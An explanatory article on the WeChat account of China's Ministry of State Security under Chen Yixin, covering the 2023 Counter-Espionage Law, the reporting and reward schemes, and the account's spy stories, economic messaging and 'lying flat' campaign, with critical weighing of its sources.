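# The WeChat account of China's Ministry of State Security under Chen Yixin

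## The ministry, its minister and the opening of the account in 2023

The Ministry of State Security (MSS) is China's main civilian intelligence agency. Its officers collect intelligence abroad, look for foreign spies at home and guard what Chinese officials call political security, meaning the rule of the Communist Party, the political system and its ideology. On 31 July 2023 the ministry opened a public account on WeChat, the messaging app that more than a billion people use. Organisations use such accounts to send articles and videos to their followers. Opening one would be routine for most ministries, but the MSS had told the public almost nothing about itself for forty years.

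### The ministry before 2023

The Chinese leadership formed the MSS in 1983 out of the party's Central Investigation Department and the counter-intelligence department of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. According to Greitens (2025), a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, in *Counter-Espionage and State Security*, one motive was the fear that foreign spies would come in as China opened its economy. Greitens stresses that the MSS began with a domestic focus and has kept it.

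The Ministry of State Security (MSS) and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, both watch people inside China, and they divide the work roughly by whether those people have foreign connections. Pei (2024), in *Piercing the Veil of Secrecy*, used local yearbooks, police gazetteers, policing textbooks and interviews with exiled dissidents to study this division. He found that the police do most of the domestic political spying, through a "political security protection" bureau that watches unregistered religious groups, protest organisers and dissidents. The MSS has a smaller part and concentrates on ethnic minorities and people it suspects of ties abroad. The police also do covert work in other countries, which is the subject of a Japanese paper by Goto and Seto (2025), *対外工作機関としての中国公安部*. It begins with an American indictment over years of international hacking, in which two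 of the ten people charged were officers of local police bureaus.

Pei had to rely on fragmentary information because official publications contain so little about the MSS. Even its size is guesswork. Greitens cites two estimates of its staff, one of 600,000 and one of 800,000, which the historian Calder Walton took from an unnamed FBI official. In the South China Morning Post's *Why China's top spy agency is stepping out of the shadows*, Wang Xiangwei, a former editor-in-chief of the newspaper, recalled that for decades the only public sign of the ministry was a name plaque on the gate of a walled compound near Tiananmen Square.

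The ministry set up a hotline for tips, 12339, in 2015, and Hong Kong Free Press (2018) reported the launch of a reporting website in Mandarin and English in 2018. In 2016, a sixteen-panel comic displayed widely in Beijing told the story of a young civil servant who gives internal documents to her red-haired foreign boyfriend, a spy. But the ministry, in Wang's phrase, "kept its thoughts private". Chris Lau reported for CNN, in *China spy agency's social media debut calls for ‘all members of society’*, that the ministry still had no public website describing what it did when the WeChat account opened.

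### Xi's doctrine and a centralised ministry

In April 2014 Xi Jinping set out the comprehensive national security concept, a doctrine that treats threats from inside and outside China as linked. Xi called the people's security the aim, political security the root and economic security the foundation, in wording that Tsinghua University (2023) reproduced for that year's National Security Education Day. In practice, this means that the party's hold on power comes first and that foreign subversion could weaken it from within. Greitens points out that the party created the MSS to counter this danger.

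The ministry looked unreliable when Xi took office. The authorities had reportedly just broken up a network of American informants, some of them inside the MSS, and the ministry was rumoured to have ties to the security chief Zhou Yongkang. Xi went on to purge both Zhou and the ministry. A reform in 2016–17 then placed local state security bureaus under "vertical leadership". Until then, a local bureau had answered both to the MSS office above it and to the local party's political-legal committee, which controlled staff numbers and most of the budget. After the reform, the power to appoint and supervise local chiefs appears to have moved into the ministry's own hierarchy. The analyst Edward Schwarck, whom Greitens quotes, considers this the most important change in Chinese civilian intelligence since 1983. In 2024 Pei still described the bureaus as answering to both the ministry and the local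 party, though several of the local records he cites on them date from the 1990s and early 2000s.

### Chen Yixin

Chen Yixin took over the ministry in October 2022. He had been a senior aide to Xi in Zhejiang, where Xi was party secretary in the 2000s, and Wang considers him a member of Xi's inner circle. In March 2018 Chen became secretary-general of the Central Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the party body that oversees law enforcement and security. In that role he ran the national office of a campaign against organised crime and corruption. In July 2020 he announced an "education and rectification" drive to enforce discipline and loyalty across the security services, including the MSS. He compared it to the Yan'an rectification, Mao Zedong's purge of the party in the 1940s.

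In May 2018, two months into the commission job, Chen gave a speech on propaganda that set out a numbered programme for "new media" in political-legal work. According to Greitens, he believes that clever use of social media helps in "winning the online ideological struggle". While Chen worked at the commission, it ran Chang An Jian, a social media account that published political commentaries and was the nearest thing to a forerunner of the MSS account.

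Chen still holds the post. The state-run China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) called him minister in mid-September, and Deccan Chronicle's *China's Spy Agency Made Advanced AI Chips Priority* (2026) named him as the ministry's chief on 22 November.

### The launch

China's legislature passed a revised Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023. In late May Xi chaired a meeting of the Central National Security Commission, the party's top body for security policy. It was the commission's first known meeting since the party congress the previous autumn and Chen's appointment. Xi stressed public communication and education about security, and the members approved a document on the subject. State media also quoted him that month as saying that China must prepare for "worst-case and most extreme scenarios", according to Radio Free Asia's *Anti-espionage means YOU!* (2023).

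The revised law, with its wider definition of espionage, took effect on 1 July. In a legal magazine article published that month, Chen called the party's leadership and ruling position the "most fundamental" thing to protect. Late in July the Chinese foreign ministry reacted angrily after William Burns, then director of the CIA, spoke publicly of "progress" in rebuilding American spy networks in China. The WeChat account opened on Monday 31 July.

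The first post came a day later, under a title that CNN translated as "Countering espionage requires the mobilization of all members of society". The ministry opened with a stock phrase of Xi's, that national security is the foundation of national rejuvenation, and described the struggle against spies as severe and complex. It wrote that espionage is so well hidden and so professional that specialised agencies cannot deal with it alone and need "the extensive participation of the people".

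Much of the post set out duties for institutions. State bodies, civic groups and companies were to prevent espionage, and the heads of industries were to take responsibility for this. News outlets, broadcasters, cultural bodies and internet providers were to help educate the public, in part by retelling typical cases. Ordinary people were to learn what to look for and report it. The ministry promised to keep its hotline and online channels open, handle reports promptly, and commend, reward and protect those who made them. *China wants to mobilize entire nation in counter-espionage* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Inquirer News, says the ministry wanted a system that makes it "normal" for the masses to take part. Chinese officials had offered money for tips for years, but it was new for the ministry to explain to the public, under its own name, why it wanted them.

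Within the week, a second article argued that punishing espionage and protecting human rights matter equally. On Thursday 3 August, the ministry issued detailed instructions on how and where to report a suspected spy, according to Global Times' *Chinese Ministry of State Security unveils channel to report espionage activities* (2023). In *Be alert*, Jack Lau saw two missions in those early weeks, enlisting the public and answering Western criticism of China's security measures. The ministry twice accused the CIA by name of trying to recruit Chinese informers, which Lau called a rare move.

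Sources disagree about the date of the account's first post. Bloomberg's *China's Spy Agency Takes to WeChat in Espionage Crackdown* (2023), written on 1 August, dates the account's opening to Monday 31 July and its first post to Tuesday 1 August. CNN and Reuters independently give the same dates. In Chinese state media, Global Times' *Balancing development and security* (2023) also dates the ministry's first article to Tuesday. Greitens dates both the opening and the post to 31 July. She may have used one date for both events, or the time difference may have misled her, since a post that goes up on Tuesday morning in Beijing appears on Monday evening in Texas. Either way, the reports from that week are more reliable.

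The account opened on 31 July 2023, and its first post appeared on 1 August. *Turtles for the Traitors* (2026), an article from Lingua Sinica, an online resource on Chinese-language media, dates the opening to April 2023, but it gives no evidence and no report from 2023 supports that date. The error may come from confusing the opening with the passage of the revised law that April.

### Why the ministry went public

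The ministry has never publicly explained how it decided to open the account, so every explanation comes from outside. Greitens's explanation relies most on timing. She told the South China Morning Post in October 2023 (*China spy agency widens remit as well as reach*) that the account "may be responding" to the commission's document and the revised law, and that the ministry might intend it largely for domestic readers. The MSS began publishing posts in English as well as Chinese only later.

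In her 2025 article, Greitens went further and read the ministry's new visibility as a sign of growing political influence. The order of events supports her first claim reasonably well. The second needs more care because, as she acknowledges, the account itself has helped persuade outsiders that the ministry is powerful, so it is not independent proof. Her better evidence is that officials with state security backgrounds have been promoted to senior posts in the party leadership.

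Xie Maosong, a researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, gave the minister more of the credit. He told the newspaper that the posts carried Chen's "signature traits" and closely resembled the commentaries on Chang An Jian. In his view, American agencies use social media for practical purposes such as recruitment, whereas the MSS account is "predominantly a propaganda channel" for promoting Xi's doctrine and raising public awareness of spies. He argued that secrecy once let the ministry act freely, but an agency that stays silent in an age of information warfare may lose control of the official story.

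The ministry's own statements support the part about doctrine. In December 2023 it called the account "an important platform" for promoting Xi's thought on the rule of law and the comprehensive national security concept. In an April 2024 article, published in English as *Fully Implement the Overall National Security Outlook*, Chen held up the account as a model of new-media education. Wang also guessed that the party was preparing to declare a "Xi Jinping Thought on National Security" and that the ministry might have been building support for it. He reported a belief that Chen had pushed for the higher profile, but did not name anyone who held it.

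Deng Yuwen, who once helped edit *Study Times*, the newspaper of the party's training school for officials, saw bureaucratic ambition in the posts. He told the South China Morning Post that the ministry wanted "a bigger voice within China" and might like to play the "wolf warrior", the Chinese nickname for a combative diplomat. He did not think the posts signalled a change in foreign policy, because Xi has the final say on relations with the United States and the ministry had always supplied some of the information he uses to decide.

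Purbrick (2025), in *MSS Sensationalizes National Security Awareness*, thinks the ministry wants to look professional. Most Chinese citizens knew little about the ministry and feared it, and he argues that it is trying to build legitimacy as their protector, much as foreign services have done. The CIA, for example, joined Twitter and Facebook in 2014, and Richard Moore had a personal Twitter account as head of Britain's MI6. The Soufan Center's *Declassified Intelligence as a Foreign Policy Tool in Great Power Competition* (2024) likewise treats the account as one case of intelligence agencies moving into public view. Purbrick's explanation does not fit easily with his own view that the posts are sensationalist and designed to shock. An agency can want to be both respected and alarming, but it is not obvious that alarming people would help it earn respect.

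These explanations can all be true, partly because they address different questions. The document and the law explain why the account opened in the summer of 2023 rather than earlier. Chen's record explains why the ministry chose social media and why it writes as it does. Outsiders can check the evidence for both explanations more easily than they can check Deng's and Purbrick's claims about motive.

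Better evidence could help separate Chen's influence from the commission's. The full text of the May document would show whether the commission told ministries to do this sort of thing or gave a general instruction that Chen took further. A plan for the account that predated the May meeting would point to Chen. A change of tone after he leaves office would also point to him, while a successor who kept the same tone would suggest that the approach had become the ministry's own.

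Deng's explanation can be tested where the ministry comments on other departments' business. In March 2024, while Premier Li Qiang was assuring foreign executives at a forum in Beijing that China was open to them, the MSS warned on WeChat of spies who use consulting work as cover. Greitens saw this as either poor coordination or a willingness to contradict other officials in public. Only the second would fit a ministry seeking more influence. Testing Purbrick's explanation would require knowing what Chinese readers thought of the ministry before and after it began to post, and he cites no survey of their views.

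## What the 2023 Counter-Espionage Law changed and how it enlists the public

The 2023 Counter-Espionage Law took effect a month before the account opened. It has 71 articles and replaced a 2014 law that had 40. Wu Yuliang, who chaired the legislative committee behind the bill, presented a full draft in August 2022, two months before Chen became minister. Wu told lawmakers that the old law left the concept of espionage unclear, had weak rules on prevention and gave officers too few administrative powers, which they can use without opening a criminal case.

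### The definition of espionage

The 2014 law defined espionage in Article 38, near the end. Most of the definition covered acting for a spy organisation, joining one or accepting a task from one. Another clause applied to anyone, even someone with no tie to a spy organisation, who stole, spied out, bought or illegally provided state secrets or intelligence for a foreign institution or individual, or who tried to turn a Chinese official against the state. The last two items were pointing out targets to an enemy and "other espionage activities".

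Lawmakers moved the definition of espionage up to Article 4 and widened it. The change that alarmed foreign companies is in the clause on people with no tie to a spy organisation. Besides state secrets and intelligence, the clause now covers "any other document, data, material or article related to national security or interests", in the National People's Congress' official English version, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023). The Chinese text has "security and interests", which is slightly narrower if a court reads it strictly. The law does not define national security or national interests.

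A new clause covers cyberattacks by or for a spy organisation on state bodies, critical information infrastructure and organisations that handle secrets. It applies to attacking, hacking into, interfering with, controlling or sabotaging their networks. In the December 2022 draft, the offence was giving a spy organisation information about security flaws in critical information infrastructure. Lawmakers also added "surrendering to" a spy organisation, coercing an official to defect, and spying on a third country from Chinese soil when this endangers China's own security.

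In *Bad As It Ever Was*, from May 2023, Jeremy Daum, a Yale legal scholar who founded the website China Law Translate, compared the two laws article by article. In the passages The Register quoted, he called the new wording "a clear expansion" of the protected material, but thought the old scope was already so broad and vague that the effect of the expansion was hard to identify. A 2001 judicial interpretation supports him. In it, the Supreme People's Court defined "intelligence", for cases of passing it abroad, as matters that concern national security and interests and that are not yet public or should not be. The new wording repeats the first condition but drops the second, so on its face it could cover published material.

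Daum worried more about the phrase "surrendering to" a spy organisation than about the cyberattack clause, which he did not think made any more acts criminal. He translates the Chinese phrase as "seeking to align with" and thought it might justify punishing fairly casual contact with foreigners.

The legislature itself regarded the new definition as wider. Wu had complained in 2022 that the concept of espionage was unclear, but by April 2023 the legislature's law committee was saying that its scope was too narrow. The final text widens the definition but does little to clarify it.

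### New and widened powers

Under Article 8 of the 2014 law, state security officers already had police powers in criminal cases, including detention and arrest. The 2023 revision mainly expanded what they can do without a criminal case. Some of these additions dated from 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, issued implementing rules that went beyond the 2014 text.

| Power | Before July 2023 | Revised law |
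|---|---|---|
| Inspect electronic devices | Equipment of organisations and individuals (2014 law, Art. 13) | Also programs and tools; a city-level security chief must approve (Art. 25) |
| Obtain records | Files, materials and articles (2014 law, Art. 10) | Also data (Art. 26), with penalties for refusing (Art. 59) |
| Question people | General power to make inquiries (2014 law, Art. 9) | Compulsory summons for up to 8 hours, or 24 in some cases (Art. 27) |
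| Look up a suspect's property | No specific article | Allowed with approval (Art. 29) |
| Stop people leaving China | Suspects (2017 rules, Art. 24) | Also citizens who might harm the country once abroad (Art. 33) |
| Deport foreigners | Allowed, with a ten-year ban on return (2014 law, Art. 34; 2017 rules, Art. 24) | The same (Art. 66) |
| Punish espionage short of a crime | Warning (2017 rules, Art. 19) | Up to 15 days' detention, and fines (Art. 54) |

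Daum's view that many amendments "incorporate previously released legal authority" is accurate for the rules on devices, deportation and most exit bans. Press accounts sometimes made the exit bans sound broader than they are. The China Project's *Should you be frightened by China's revision to the anti-espionage law?* (2023) reported that the authorities could stop anyone under investigation, Chinese or foreign, from leaving if they considered that person a potential risk abroad. Under Article 33, officials can stop Chinese citizens from leaving because of what they might do abroad, but they can stop foreigners only on suspicion of espionage. The law defines espionage so broadly that this limit may not protect foreigners much.

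His argument is weaker on penalties. Under Article 54, the MSS can fine an individual up to 50,000 yuan and an organisation up to 500,000 yuan for espionage that is not a crime. When the illegal gains reach those sums, the fine can be five times the gains. The ministry can also advise other regulators to suspend a company's business or revoke its licence. The penalty for refusing to give evidence about another person's spying became partly milder. It used to be up to 15 days' detention and is now up to 10, with a possible fine of 30,000 yuan.

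Lawmakers also added some limits. Two officers must be present for searches and seizures, and they must record the important ones on video. *The New Amendments to the PRC's Counter-Espionage Law*, an article on a legal blog, cautions against trusting any of this because the secret police "are free to ignore it". Comparing the law's articles does not show how closely officers follow them.

### What citizens, companies and the media must do

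Article 7 of the 2023 law repeats the 2014 wording that state security organs "must rely on the support of the people". The law also carries over citizens' duties to report espionage promptly when they discover it, assist investigators, answer them truthfully and keep any secrets they learn in the process. Neither version penalizes simply failing to report, but citizens are liable if they help a spy or refuse to tell investigators about a spying crime they know of.

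Article 12 of the law requires every company and public institution to take precautions against espionage, educate its staff about national security and organise them to prevent spying. If a company neglects these duties, the ministry can order it to improve, then summon its managers for a talk. If harm results, the ministry can issue a warning or a public criticism. Organisations that officials class as especially vulnerable must also secure their premises and networks and keep checking on certain staff after they leave. Telecoms, internet and delivery companies must help with investigations. The ministry had already issued rules on precautions in 2021. CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises exporters on security controls, translated them in full in *中国の改正「反スパイ法」に関する補足（その2）* (2023).

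Article 13, on publicity, is the part of the law most relevant to the WeChat account. It requires government departments and news, broadcasting, cultural and internet organisations to educate the public about espionage. Lawmakers added the media's duty in December 2022, and in April 2023 they added a requirement for state security organs to guide this public education. Both changes came after Chen's appointment, and officials from his ministry sat in on the committee's meetings, according to its reports. But the committee attributed the ideas to lawmakers, local authorities and government departments in general, so Chen's own role is unknown.

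### Reporting a suspicion and collecting a reward

People can report suspicions by calling the 12339 hotline, using the reporting website, writing a letter or visiting a state security office. ARC Watching's *中国､報奨額200万円の密告奨励制度を新設* (2022) notes that the authorities prefer real names but accept anonymous tips. If someone goes to the police instead, Article 16 requires the police to pass the case to state security at once.

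The ministry issued national rules on rewards for tips in June 2022, four months before Chen arrived. To qualify, a tip must be specific, new to the authorities, and helpful in preventing or punishing a crime (Zhao, 2022, *Reporting suspicious acts will net citizens rewards*). The informant receives money or an honorary certificate. Sixth Tone's *China Offers Rewards Over $15,000 for National Security Tipoffs* (2022) describes four levels of payment, from less than 10,000 yuan to more than 100,000.

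The better-known figure of 500,000 yuan is the maximum reward under a scheme that the city of Beijing started in 2017. Chinese state media reported that the scheme drew nearly 5,000 tips within a year and paid people including researchers and taxi drivers, according to a June 2022 CNN report in Japanese. The number of tips does not show how many were accurate or led to a spy, or how many people received close to the maximum.

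The reward also entered online slang. Nationalists call people they consider traitors "walking 500k", meaning that each is worth a payment to whoever reports them. When the national scheme offered lower sums, some users joked that traitors had fallen in value because there were now so many, according to CNN's *China offers $15,000 cash — or a 'spiritual reward' — for national security tip-offs* (2022).

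State security organs must keep an informant's information confidential. Informants can ask for protection if helping has put them or their close relatives in danger, and anyone who retaliates against them faces up to 10 days' detention even if the act is not a crime. Most of this was already in the 2014 law. The 2023 revision added compensation for lost property and help with resettlement.

Since 2016, officials have promoted public vigilance across the country every 15 April, National Security Education Day. In 2018 and 2020, the education ministry issued instructions for teaching national security in schools and universities. Chen therefore inherited the hotline, the website, the rewards, the annual day and a draft law, and in his first year he mostly promoted them. Greitens recounts that Chen, in a 2023 commentary for *Study Times*, urged officials to study the new law and use "legal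 tools" to shape national security. By April 2024, he was also calling for better reporting platforms.

### A worked example: market research sent abroad

Suppose a consultancy in Shanghai emails a German carmaker a report on Chinese battery suppliers, based on interviews and purchased data. Because a foreign institution is paying for the work, Article 4 could apply to the consultancy even though no spy organisation is involved. The report contains no state secrets, but figures on the suppliers' production capacity could be "data related to national security or interests" if officials consider batteries strategic.

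For the law to apply, the consultancy must also have stolen the material, spied it out, or illegally bought or provided it. Sending public sales figures does not easily fit any of these descriptions, but paying an engineer for a supplier's unpublished production numbers comes much closer. No article of the law defines when buying or providing such material is illegal, so that may depend on other rules, such as those on exporting data.

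State security officers make the first decision in a case. With a city-level chief's approval, they can inspect a consultancy's laptops and demand its files. The state security organ can also impose a fine itself. Zhong Lun's *Navigating China's National Security Compliance*, a guide by a Chinese law firm, notes that the same organs also carry out criminal investigations.

If state security officers suspect a crime involving a consultancy's report, Article 38 requires the state secrets protection department to judge whether the report contains state secrets or intelligence. The article does not mention the law's new category of other documents and data, and no other article names anyone to assess it. The consultancy can ask for a review of a fine within 60 days and then sue. The ministry's decision to deport a foreign employee is final.

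Under the 2014 law, officers would have had to call the battery figures "intelligence", which the court's 2001 definition would have made fairly easy if the figures were unpublished. The new wording matters more for a report compiled from public sources, because the consultancy could once have argued that nothing in it was secret.

### Foreign companies and the ministry's reply

The raids that frightened foreign companies came before the revised law took effect. In March 2023 the authorities raided the Beijing office of Mintz Group, an American firm that investigates potential business partners, and detained five Chinese employees. They later questioned staff at the consultancy Bain in Shanghai. *China's sweeping new anti-espionage law comes into effect* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023) covered both cases and noted that in May a 78-year-old American had received a life sentence for spying. That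 month, state television also broadcast raids on Capvision, a company that connects clients with industry experts. Officials did all this under the old law, which is perhaps the best evidence for Daum's argument.

Beijing's statistics bureau fined Mintz about $1.5 million in 2023 for carrying out surveys without approval, which is not an espionage offence, and the firm said in March 2025 that all five of its detained employees were free. Officers also detained an employee of the Japanese drug company Astellas in March 2023. In July 2025 a Beijing court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for espionage.

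Companies objected mainly to the uncertainty. Lester Ross, a lawyer at the American Chamber of Commerce in China, worried that fear of being branded spies would stop staff from gathering information their employers needed (investingLive, *China's new espionage law likely to discourage foreign capital inflow*, 2023, citing the Wall Street Journal). Marina Yue Zhang's *China's new anti-espionage law is sending a chill through foreign corporations* (2023) described hotline posters, street banners, and state companies keeping their distance from foreign consultancies.

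On 30 June 2023, the day before the law took effect, the US National Counterintelligence and Security Center warned American companies in *Safeguarding Our Future* (2023) that Chinese authorities could consider any document or data relevant to national security, and that journalists, academics and researchers were at risk too. This fairly describes the law's undefined terms, but by leaving out the requirement that someone steal, spy out, or illegally buy or provide the material, the bulletin makes the clause look even broader than it is.

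The ministry had its own reasons for watching business, as in 2021 Dong Jingwei, then a deputy minister, said that economic and financial espionage cases had increased sevenfold in five years. According to Greitens, the leadership put Chen in charge of scrutinising foreign companies more closely in 2023. The ministry was also answering complaints about the law by early August that year, when CISTEC gave Japanese exporters a summary of the ministry's official explanation.

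The account later defended the revision more fully in its first posts published in both Chinese and English. One called the revision "Timely, Appropriate, Adequate". The other dismissed as "Nonsense!" the claim that the law was making China a worse place to do business. Greitens dates the posts to December 2023 in her text but to 31 January and 1 February 2024 in her notes. The notes are more likely to be right because they give exact dates. She suggests that the use of English may mean the ministry was paying more attention to foreign readers.

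In late February 2024 the legislature revised the state secrets law for the first time in more than a decade, effective 1 May. Phoebe Zhang reported in *China to tighten its state secrets law* that the draft barred state employees with access to secrets from travelling abroad without permission, even for a period after leaving their jobs. The ministry issued its warning about consultancies in March, during Premier Li's forum for foreign executives. The law still did not define the "national interests" that those executives' market research might harm.

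## What the posts say, and what counts of them show

The ministry's staff use the account to post about foreign consultancies, but they also post spy stories, attacks on American policy, comic strips and travel advice. In June 2026 they warned of sea turtles carrying sensors. Three outside reviews have each counted different things in the account's posts.

### Counting posts and readers

The South China Morning Post looked at the account's output in September 2023, its second month. The summary under the newspaper's headline gave a figure of "almost 40" articles and commentaries, or roughly nine a week. The text gave "almost 50", or roughly twelve a week, plus three videos. The newspaper did not explain the difference. Nearly 30 per cent of the account's posts dealt with past or present American intelligence operations in China.

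In November 2025 Purbrick reported a total of 269 posts. He almost certainly meant posts from that year, though his wording could also mean every post since the launch. His article appeared on 7 November, so 269 posts since January would be about six a week, which fits the "near-daily" output that Nectar Gan described for CNN in April 2024 (Gan, in *China sees foreign threats ‘everywhere’ as powerful spy agency takes center stage*). Over the account's whole life, 269 posts would average just over two a week, and about a sixth of them would have appeared in September 2023 alone.

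The ministry may therefore have posted less often in 2025 than in the account's second month, but the two counts may not have followed the same rules. Greitens notes that some posts are copied from state media or other government bodies, and one reviewer may have included these while the other left them out.

Radio Free Asia's *How not to get seduced by foreign spies* (2025) reported a much lower figure, only four warnings from the ministry in all of 2024. That cannot be the account's total output, because by the end of March 2024 the ministry had already launched a comic series, listed ten offences that could lead to questioning, defended the Counter-Espionage Law twice, and warned about consultancies and "exotic beauties". Radio Free Asia may have counted only posts under the slogan "National Security is Everyone's Responsibility", which it used when it counted five warnings in January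 2025.

On 23 June 2026, China Digital Times, an outlet that tracks Chinese media and censorship, published a review of three years of the ministry's posts. The review, which Lingua Sinica summarised, identified more than 30 everyday situations that the ministry had described as channels for foreign infiltration, including dating apps, Bluetooth earbuds, job advertisements and study abroad. The reviewers concluded that the ministry's idea of "external hostile forces" had widened.

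The list is good evidence that the idea is broad, but weaker evidence that it has grown, because a running total of different situations can only rise, even if the ministry's outlook stays the same. The early posts were already broad. In 2023 the ministry announced that it had found hundreds of "illegal" weather stations spying for foreign countries, some of them in major grain-growing regions. Counting the new situations in each year would be a fairer test.

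The list also mixes odd warnings with conventional ones. The turtle warning comes from a post of 12 June 2026, which Global Times covered in *MSS warns of overseas spies using 'spy turtles, spy fish'* (2026). The ministry wrote that animals fitted with sensors were sending water temperature, salinity and current data abroad by satellite. In the same post, it described a foreign research institute's buoy that could record Chinese submarines' sound signatures, which any navy would want to protect.

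Readership is harder to measure than output, because the ministry has not disclosed its follower count and WeChat stops displaying an article's reads at 100,000. The South China Morning Post found 36 articles that had reached this ceiling by early October 2023. Gan wrote that posts regularly get "hundreds of thousands of views". The public article counter cannot show numbers that high, so she may have been referring to videos. Two counter-intelligence videos from August 2023 each passed a million views.

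Chinese news outlets also republish many of the posts, and Purbrick thinks this is probably coordinated. The copies reach readers whom the ministry's own counter misses. But editors who reprint a powerful ministry's article may be following instructions, so the reprints are poor evidence of public interest. People may also open a post to laugh at it, as many did in April 2026. None of the three reviews measured whether readers changed their behavior.

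### Spy stories, commentaries and comics

Many of the posts are short stories about espionage with a clear moral. In one from October 2025, which Purbrick recounts, an attractive travel blogger offers to pay Xiaojie, a university student in Tibet, to film a list of places. Thanks to his national security education, Xiaojie realises that some of the places are next to military sites, and he calls the ministry's hotline. Officers find that the "blogger" has approached more than 100 people.

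An August 2025 post contrasted a bad citizen with a good one. The authorities arrested a researcher surnamed Zhang, who had taken paid consulting work from a foreign spy and sold him large amounts of classified data. Mr Liu, a volunteer for a biology magazine, agreed to photograph a species living in a city. He became suspicious when the requests turned to details of the area, called the hotline and received a reward.

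The ministry still uses this form. In June 2026 it described a defence researcher who had disclosed project details as a paid consultant to a foreign company. He reported himself and was spared prosecution, according to Global Times' *Defense industry employee spared from prosecution* (2026). On 26 November it published three cases of people approached through social media, covered in Global Times' *China's MSS exposes foreign espionage cases* (2026). In one, a man in a border region sent nearly 100 photographs of a military installation to an online girlfriend who claimed she had once dreamed of being a pilot. In another, an unemployed man was paid 500 yuan an assignment to take pictures along the border.

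The posts can be lurid. In one from early 2025, the idea of selling secrets drags a man surnamed Han towards crime "like the claws of a demon". When officers burst in, he collapses and tells them he did not expect them to be so fast.

The ministry's commentaries on the United States resemble foreign ministry statements more than security advice. It signs its commentaries "Anping", a pseudonym that sounds like a Chinese abbreviation of "MSS commentary". In 2023 Anping attacked Washington's "Cold War mindset" and dismissed its policy of "managed competition" with China as the old "engagement and containment" under a new name.

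Some posts about the United States contain news. One was China's first official acknowledgement that the US National Security Agency had hacked the telecoms company Huawei, which documents leaked by Edward Snowden had revealed in 2013. In another, the ministry announced that it had caught a Chinese official, surnamed Hao, whom it accused the CIA of recruiting in Japan. The ministry also publishes history, such as the story of Douglas Mackiernan, the first CIA officer to die in the line of duty, who was shot in April 1950 while fleeing China through Tibet. Greitens reads that article as a lesson in the party's ability to defeat CIA plots.

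In January 2024 the ministry started a comic series about five secret police officers, the "Shenyin Special Investigation Squad", and said real operations had inspired the plots. In one instalment the squad tracks foreign-looking characters who pretend to survey land for housing while seeking rare earth metals. In another, an officer takes a job at a consulting firm to investigate it.

That April, for National Security Education Day, the ministry released a three-minute video in which one spy poses as a street photographer, a laboratory technician, a businessman and a food delivery driver. The narrator warns over ominous music that "they are everywhere". Members of the public send in tips, the police catch the man, and the narrator calls China's 1.4 billion people "1.4 billion lines of defense".

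### Talking down the economy

On 14 December 2023 the ministry published an article about economic security that contained no spy story. Two days earlier the party had finished its annual economic planning conference, where leaders decided to strengthen "economic propaganda" and promote the economy's bright prospects, as CISTEC explained to Japanese exporters.

The ministry called the economy a crucial battlefield between major powers. It wrote that "various clichés" about China's economy kept appearing, and that these built a "discourse trap" or "cognitive trap" about China's decline out of false narratives. It promised to crack down on economic crimes that harm national security. In the passages translated in Chinascope's *State Security Ministry*, the ministry did not identify who was behind the false narratives, any false statistic or any crime. CISTEC traced the legal basis for the threat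 to Article 8 of the 2017 rules on the Counter-Espionage Law, which covers acts other than espionage that endanger national security.

Around the same time, the social media platform Weibo told some users to stop making pessimistic comments about the economy or face severe penalties, according to a Voice of America report that Chinascope summarised. Some Chinese users replied that banning bad news would make the economy look worse. By early February 2024, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that gloomy articles from business outlets such as Caixin had become unavailable online. CISTEC's summary of that report lists the ministry's warning as one cause and pressure from Xi's close aides as another. Censors would probably have acted even without the ministry's article, since the party had already ordered more positive messaging about the economy.

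People found other places to complain. In early February 2024, the American embassy posted on Weibo about giraffe conservation in Namibia, and users filled the page with complaints about the falling stock market. The Atlas News (2024) counted 167,000 comments.

Wang Xiangwei, the former editor who wrote about the account in the South China Morning Post, accepted that the ministry had good reasons to address the public, but thought its "daily musings" on the economy would frighten already nervous investors. He asked whether the ministry meant to go after everyone who doubted economic policy, and said there were "too many of them, to begin with".

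### Blaming foreigners for "lying flat"

"Lying flat" is a Chinese expression for giving up on competitive work and living simply. *China's youth are ditching the rat race*, a 2026 CNN report by Zhuang, traced it to a 2021 post on a forum run by the search company Baidu. On 28 April 2026 the ministry blamed foreigners for spreading the idea. It also released a video of a young officer delivering the message.

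In the article, the Ministry of State Security (2026) argued that hostile forces abroad exaggerate social anxieties and promote the idea that "effort is useless". It said this turns personal hardship into hostility between groups, so that young people lose the will to strive and society's values weaken. In its one sentence of evidence, the ministry said state security agencies had found one foreign organisation funding media and think tanks to spread the view that striving means being exploited, and another paying "lying flat influencers" to mass-produce short videos.

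The ministry named neither organisation and gave no sums, dates or examples of the videos. Even if both organisations did pay, the ministry offered no evidence that the videos reached many young people and changed their minds, which it would need to show that the money created the mood. Its other argument, that the countries concerned work hard themselves and recruit talent at high salaries, has no bearing on who paid whom.

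Many Chinese readers noticed the gap. Shijie Wang (2026), in *Blaming ‘Foreign Forces’ Backfires for Beijing*, sorted their replies into four kinds:

- Some demanded evidence. A young Maoist commentator argued in a video that the ministry owed the public details, and censors removed it within hours.
- Others asked how to collect the foreign money, and circulated fake screenshots of payments from Donald Trump.
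- A third group offered to strive if they could do it at the state tobacco or oil company, where pay is high and insiders' children often get the jobs.
- Young leftists dug up a 1974 *People's Daily* article that praised Soviet workers for slowing down and accused Moscow of using "empty talk about labor" to hide class conflict.

A former prosecutor from Anhui found the article troubling as well as unconvincing. He said treating comments on lifestyle as a security matter recalled the Cultural Revolution, according to Chinascope's *Public Skepticism Over China’s Claim* (2026). These replies are not a representative sample of readers, because censors removed some of the criticism, and readers who agreed with the ministry had less reason to write and gave reporters less to quote.

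Critics had better evidence that young people face real difficulties. Official unemployment among 16- to 24-year-olds was 16.9 per cent in March 2026. For those aged 25 to 29 it reached a record 7.7 per cent, according to a Wall Street Journal report reprinted in China Heritage's *Seeds of Fire 40th Anniversary* (2026). Shijie Wang also cites an average working week of 48.8 hours to argue that people talk about "lying flat" but don't live that way. That figure is less useful because it leaves out anyone who has given up work.

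China Digital Times considered this the first time the ministry had treated a social mood, rather than concrete acts of espionage, as a security threat. The December 2023 article is a strong counterexample. It targeted pessimism about the economy, described harm to confidence, and accused nobody of stealing anything. In December 2024 the ministry also warned that foreign agents were flooding comment sections with rumours to undermine trust in government policy, as Shine reported in *Be ware of spies in your comments section*.

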